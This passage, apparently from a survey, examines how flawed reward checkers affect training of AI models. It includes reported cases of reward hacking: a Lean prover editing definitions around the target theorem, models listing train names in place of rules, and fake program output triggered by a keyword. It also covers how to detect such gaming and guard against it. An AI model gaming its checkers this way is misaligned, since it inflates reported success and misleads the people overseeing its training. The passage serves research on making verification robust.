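A grader's settings matter as much as its design. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit in which four configurations of common graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewrites. Another grader in the audit allowed a small relative error, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. A test on small numbers would have suggested that the grader never accepted a wrong answer.

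Having a second judge review rejected answers recovers some of the loss. When Huang and colleagues added a small language model as the second judge, the trained model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. The second judge in *TinyV* raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take about 6% longer, but *TinyV* doesn't report how often that judge passes wrong answers.

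A more accurate second judge can be worse for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on labeled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed test. A model trained with this judge then found patterns that the judge wrongly accepted, so the model's reward rose while its real accuracy fell. Generative judges, which write out their reasoning, were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text. A judge that returned only a verdict was fooled by these patterns much less often, and a training run with it showed no sign of the model exploiting the judge's errors.

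### Wrong passes under repeated search

Wrong passes do more damage than abstentions when correct answers are rare. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct candidates that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong ones that it passes. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is:

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose π is 1%, t is 70% and f is 1%. Of 10,000 candidates, the checker passes 70 of the 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 70 of the 169 accepted candidates (41%) are correct.

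| Checker | Correct share of accepted candidates | Average tries until a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 70% of correct, 1% of wrong | 41% | 59 |
| Passes 100% of correct, 1% of wrong | 50% | 50 |
| Passes 70% of correct, 0.1% of wrong | 88% | 125 |
| Passes 70% of correct, none of the wrong | 100% | 143 |

Removing every abstention raises the share of accepted candidates that are correct only from 41% to 50%. Removing the wrong passes raises it to 100%, but the agent then needs more tries. Extra computing power can make up for abstentions by allowing more tries, but it can't make up for wrong passes, because an agent that searches until something passes stops at the first accepted candidate, whether or not it is correct. The correct share falls on harder problems. If only 0.1% of candidates are correct, 6.5% of those the first checker accepts are correct.

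When Vamshi and Yang audited Lean proofs, they found more false ones as the number of attempts per problem grew. At 32 attempts, they removed 4 false proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from tree search, roughly half as many as at 128. They don't attribute the higher counts under tree search to the search itself.

### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

A checker may still be usable for training even if only 41% of the answers it accepts are correct. In the example, a correct answer earns a reward 70% of the time (t) and a wrong one 1% of the time (f). The difference, J = t − f, is 0.69. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with random checker errors and predicts that the model keeps improving while J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. By this account, a checker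 that never passes a wrong answer and abstains at random can slow learning but not reverse it.

The theory holds fairly well, with exceptions. In the survey's summary of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of attempts lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Wrong passes also seem to do more harm than wrong rejections at the same J. In the *Rate or Fate?* experiments, a model scored 20.8 when trained without checker errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes.

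Real checkers make systematic errors. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out. Suppose the 99 wrong passes in the example all use one trick that always works. The trick earns a reward on every attempt, while a correct answer earns one only 70% of the time. Training would then reinforce the trick more than correct answers, and the checker's abstentions would widen the gap.

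Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by making their checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Without this flaw in the checker, the trained model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to sound reasoning, and its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake program output with arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and whether answers containing it tended to be right.

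The checker's initial error rate predicted the results of training poorly. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value. Accepting only those on one side of the true value halved the range of accepted wrong answers but led to worse results, because the reward then consistently pushed the model's answers toward that side.

### Models that gamed their checkers

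*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) gives the clearest example from a large model. The team was training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs when the pass rate surged around step 80. The check confirmed only that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, so the model could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and imports, and had learned to cheat this way.

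The team added a stricter check that analyzes the structure of the whole file, then resumed training from step 80. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Check | Trained on the faulty check (step 100) | Trained on the repaired check (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also has the right target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
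| Also passes the strict check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The faulty check alone would have led to choosing the wrong model. It accepted 999 proofs from the first model and 702 from the second, but only 286 of the first model's also passed the strict check, compared with 499 of the second's. The second model's 48.7% success rate under the strict check may still be too high, because the model was trained against that check and could have learned to exploit gaps in it too.

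*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. A model is given some trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests whether the answer labels those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter checker renames all the trains and cars first, so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

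Two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model were trained, one with each checker. When the simple checker was used for training, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The simple checker's score then kept climbing while the strict checker's leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the strict checker was used, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

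Some commercial models used the same shortcut. GPT-5 Nano listed names on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini never did so at low reasoning effort, but did on more than 80 of 1,000 tasks at high effort. The models that Helff and colleagues believe had no RLVR training never used the shortcut. For closed models, they are guessing how the developer trained them, so the two training runs are stronger evidence.

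A sound checker can accept a program that doesn't do the intended task if the specification is weak. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification. The share of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from programs that met an incomplete specification without doing the intended task.

Wrong passes don't always lead to gaming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about 3 per task) or a newer set (about 105 per task). The weaker, original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the two groups of models ended only 0.20 points apart, and Zhang ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

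The tests were faulty, since nearly half of the wrong passes in the main experiment rewarded code with real bugs. But the bugs were ordinary mistakes that the model already made before training. They had no trick in common that the model could learn, and their share didn't grow over 400 steps. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find a trick. Helff and colleagues saw no shortcuts in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but found 13 in a successor with more RLVR training.

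Before training starts, a developer can look for wrong solutions that the checker accepts and a model could learn to exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to the reward checker, for example to see whether it accepts printed output as proof that a program works. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model before training. The tasks where the weak tests passed wrong solutions were largely the ones that later gave undeserved rewards.

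### What a counterexample adds

A checker that is sound in rejecting can often return a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. This is much more informative than a score of zero. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured the difference on small programs with seven operators, each AND, OR or XOR. The search had to find which of the 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs matched a hidden target.

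Trying the programs in a fixed order took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. In the guided version, the checker returned an input on which the program was wrong, along with the correct output. The search kept every counterexample and skipped any program that got one of them wrong. The average fell to 10.42 calls, and no run needed more than 35. This average is close to the 11 or so calls that would be enough if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining programs.

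The guided search could not solve anything new. Both versions eventually found all 2,187 targets and stopped at the same program each time. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the operators, just 81 targets were reachable, however good the search was. The method also depends on the counterexamples being true. If a learned judge produced a false one, the search could discard the correct program and never return to it.

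Lu's experiment used an exhaustive search with no language model, and the count leaves out the work of comparing programs with stored counterexamples. The savings therefore matter most when the checker is the slow part. Looser feedback also seems to help in training. After removing tasks with weak specifications, Tan gave the model the verifier's messages and let it try again, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The messages can also help a model cheat, because a model that is shown an input it failed on can write a special case for it.

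### Training against the deployed checker

A good reason to train an agent against the checker it will face in deployment is that the checker can then certify more of its work, which leaves reviewers fewer harmless actions to check. For example, the agent can learn to write `&&` instead of a semicolon.

The argument against training on the verdicts is that it also rewards any action the checker wrongly passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training logs alone can't reveal these errors in general. If the checker would give the same verdicts whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong, the logs would be identical in both cases, and no method that uses only the logs could tell them apart. Logs can still give grounds for suspicion, as the surge at step 80 did, but confirming it takes information from outside the checker.

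The researchers then trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2%. Auditing every accepted answer raised it only to 97.2%. The shortcut was unusually easy to find because each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass, and the researchers had first trained the model partly on such answers.

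Egashira and colleagues also mixed in a perfect checker. Using it on every tenth step was enough when the flaw had only held accuracy back. When the flaw caused a collapse, they needed it on every second step, and in most cases the model still kept the habit that triggered the flaw.

A checker that supplies rewards can no longer measure the model independently, so a developer should keep at least one checker out of training. The held-back checker should work differently from the training checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to evaluate it. The developer should also avoid using the held-back checker's scores to choose between many versions of the model, because repeated selection is a weak form of training.

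The running example suggests which checker to keep out of training. Take double approval again, with a classifier that has auto mode's error rates and a static checker whose one flaw lets through 1 of the 100 harmful actions. Suppose training against the static checker raises the share of harmless actions it certifies from 70% to 90%, but in the worst case also teaches the agent to exploit the flaw for every harmful action.

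| Checkers used in training | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions that run, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,998 | 1 |
| Static checker | 1,026 | 17 |
| Static checker and classifier | 990 | 100 |

The figure of 17 assumes that the classifier's miss rate stays the same for actions that exploit the flaw. Training against the static checker as well as deploying it prevents almost 2,000 harmless actions from being blocked. Adding the classifier to the reward prevents at most 36 more from being blocked, and could let through 83 more harmful actions. With these figures, the developer should train against the static checker and keep the classifier out of the reward.
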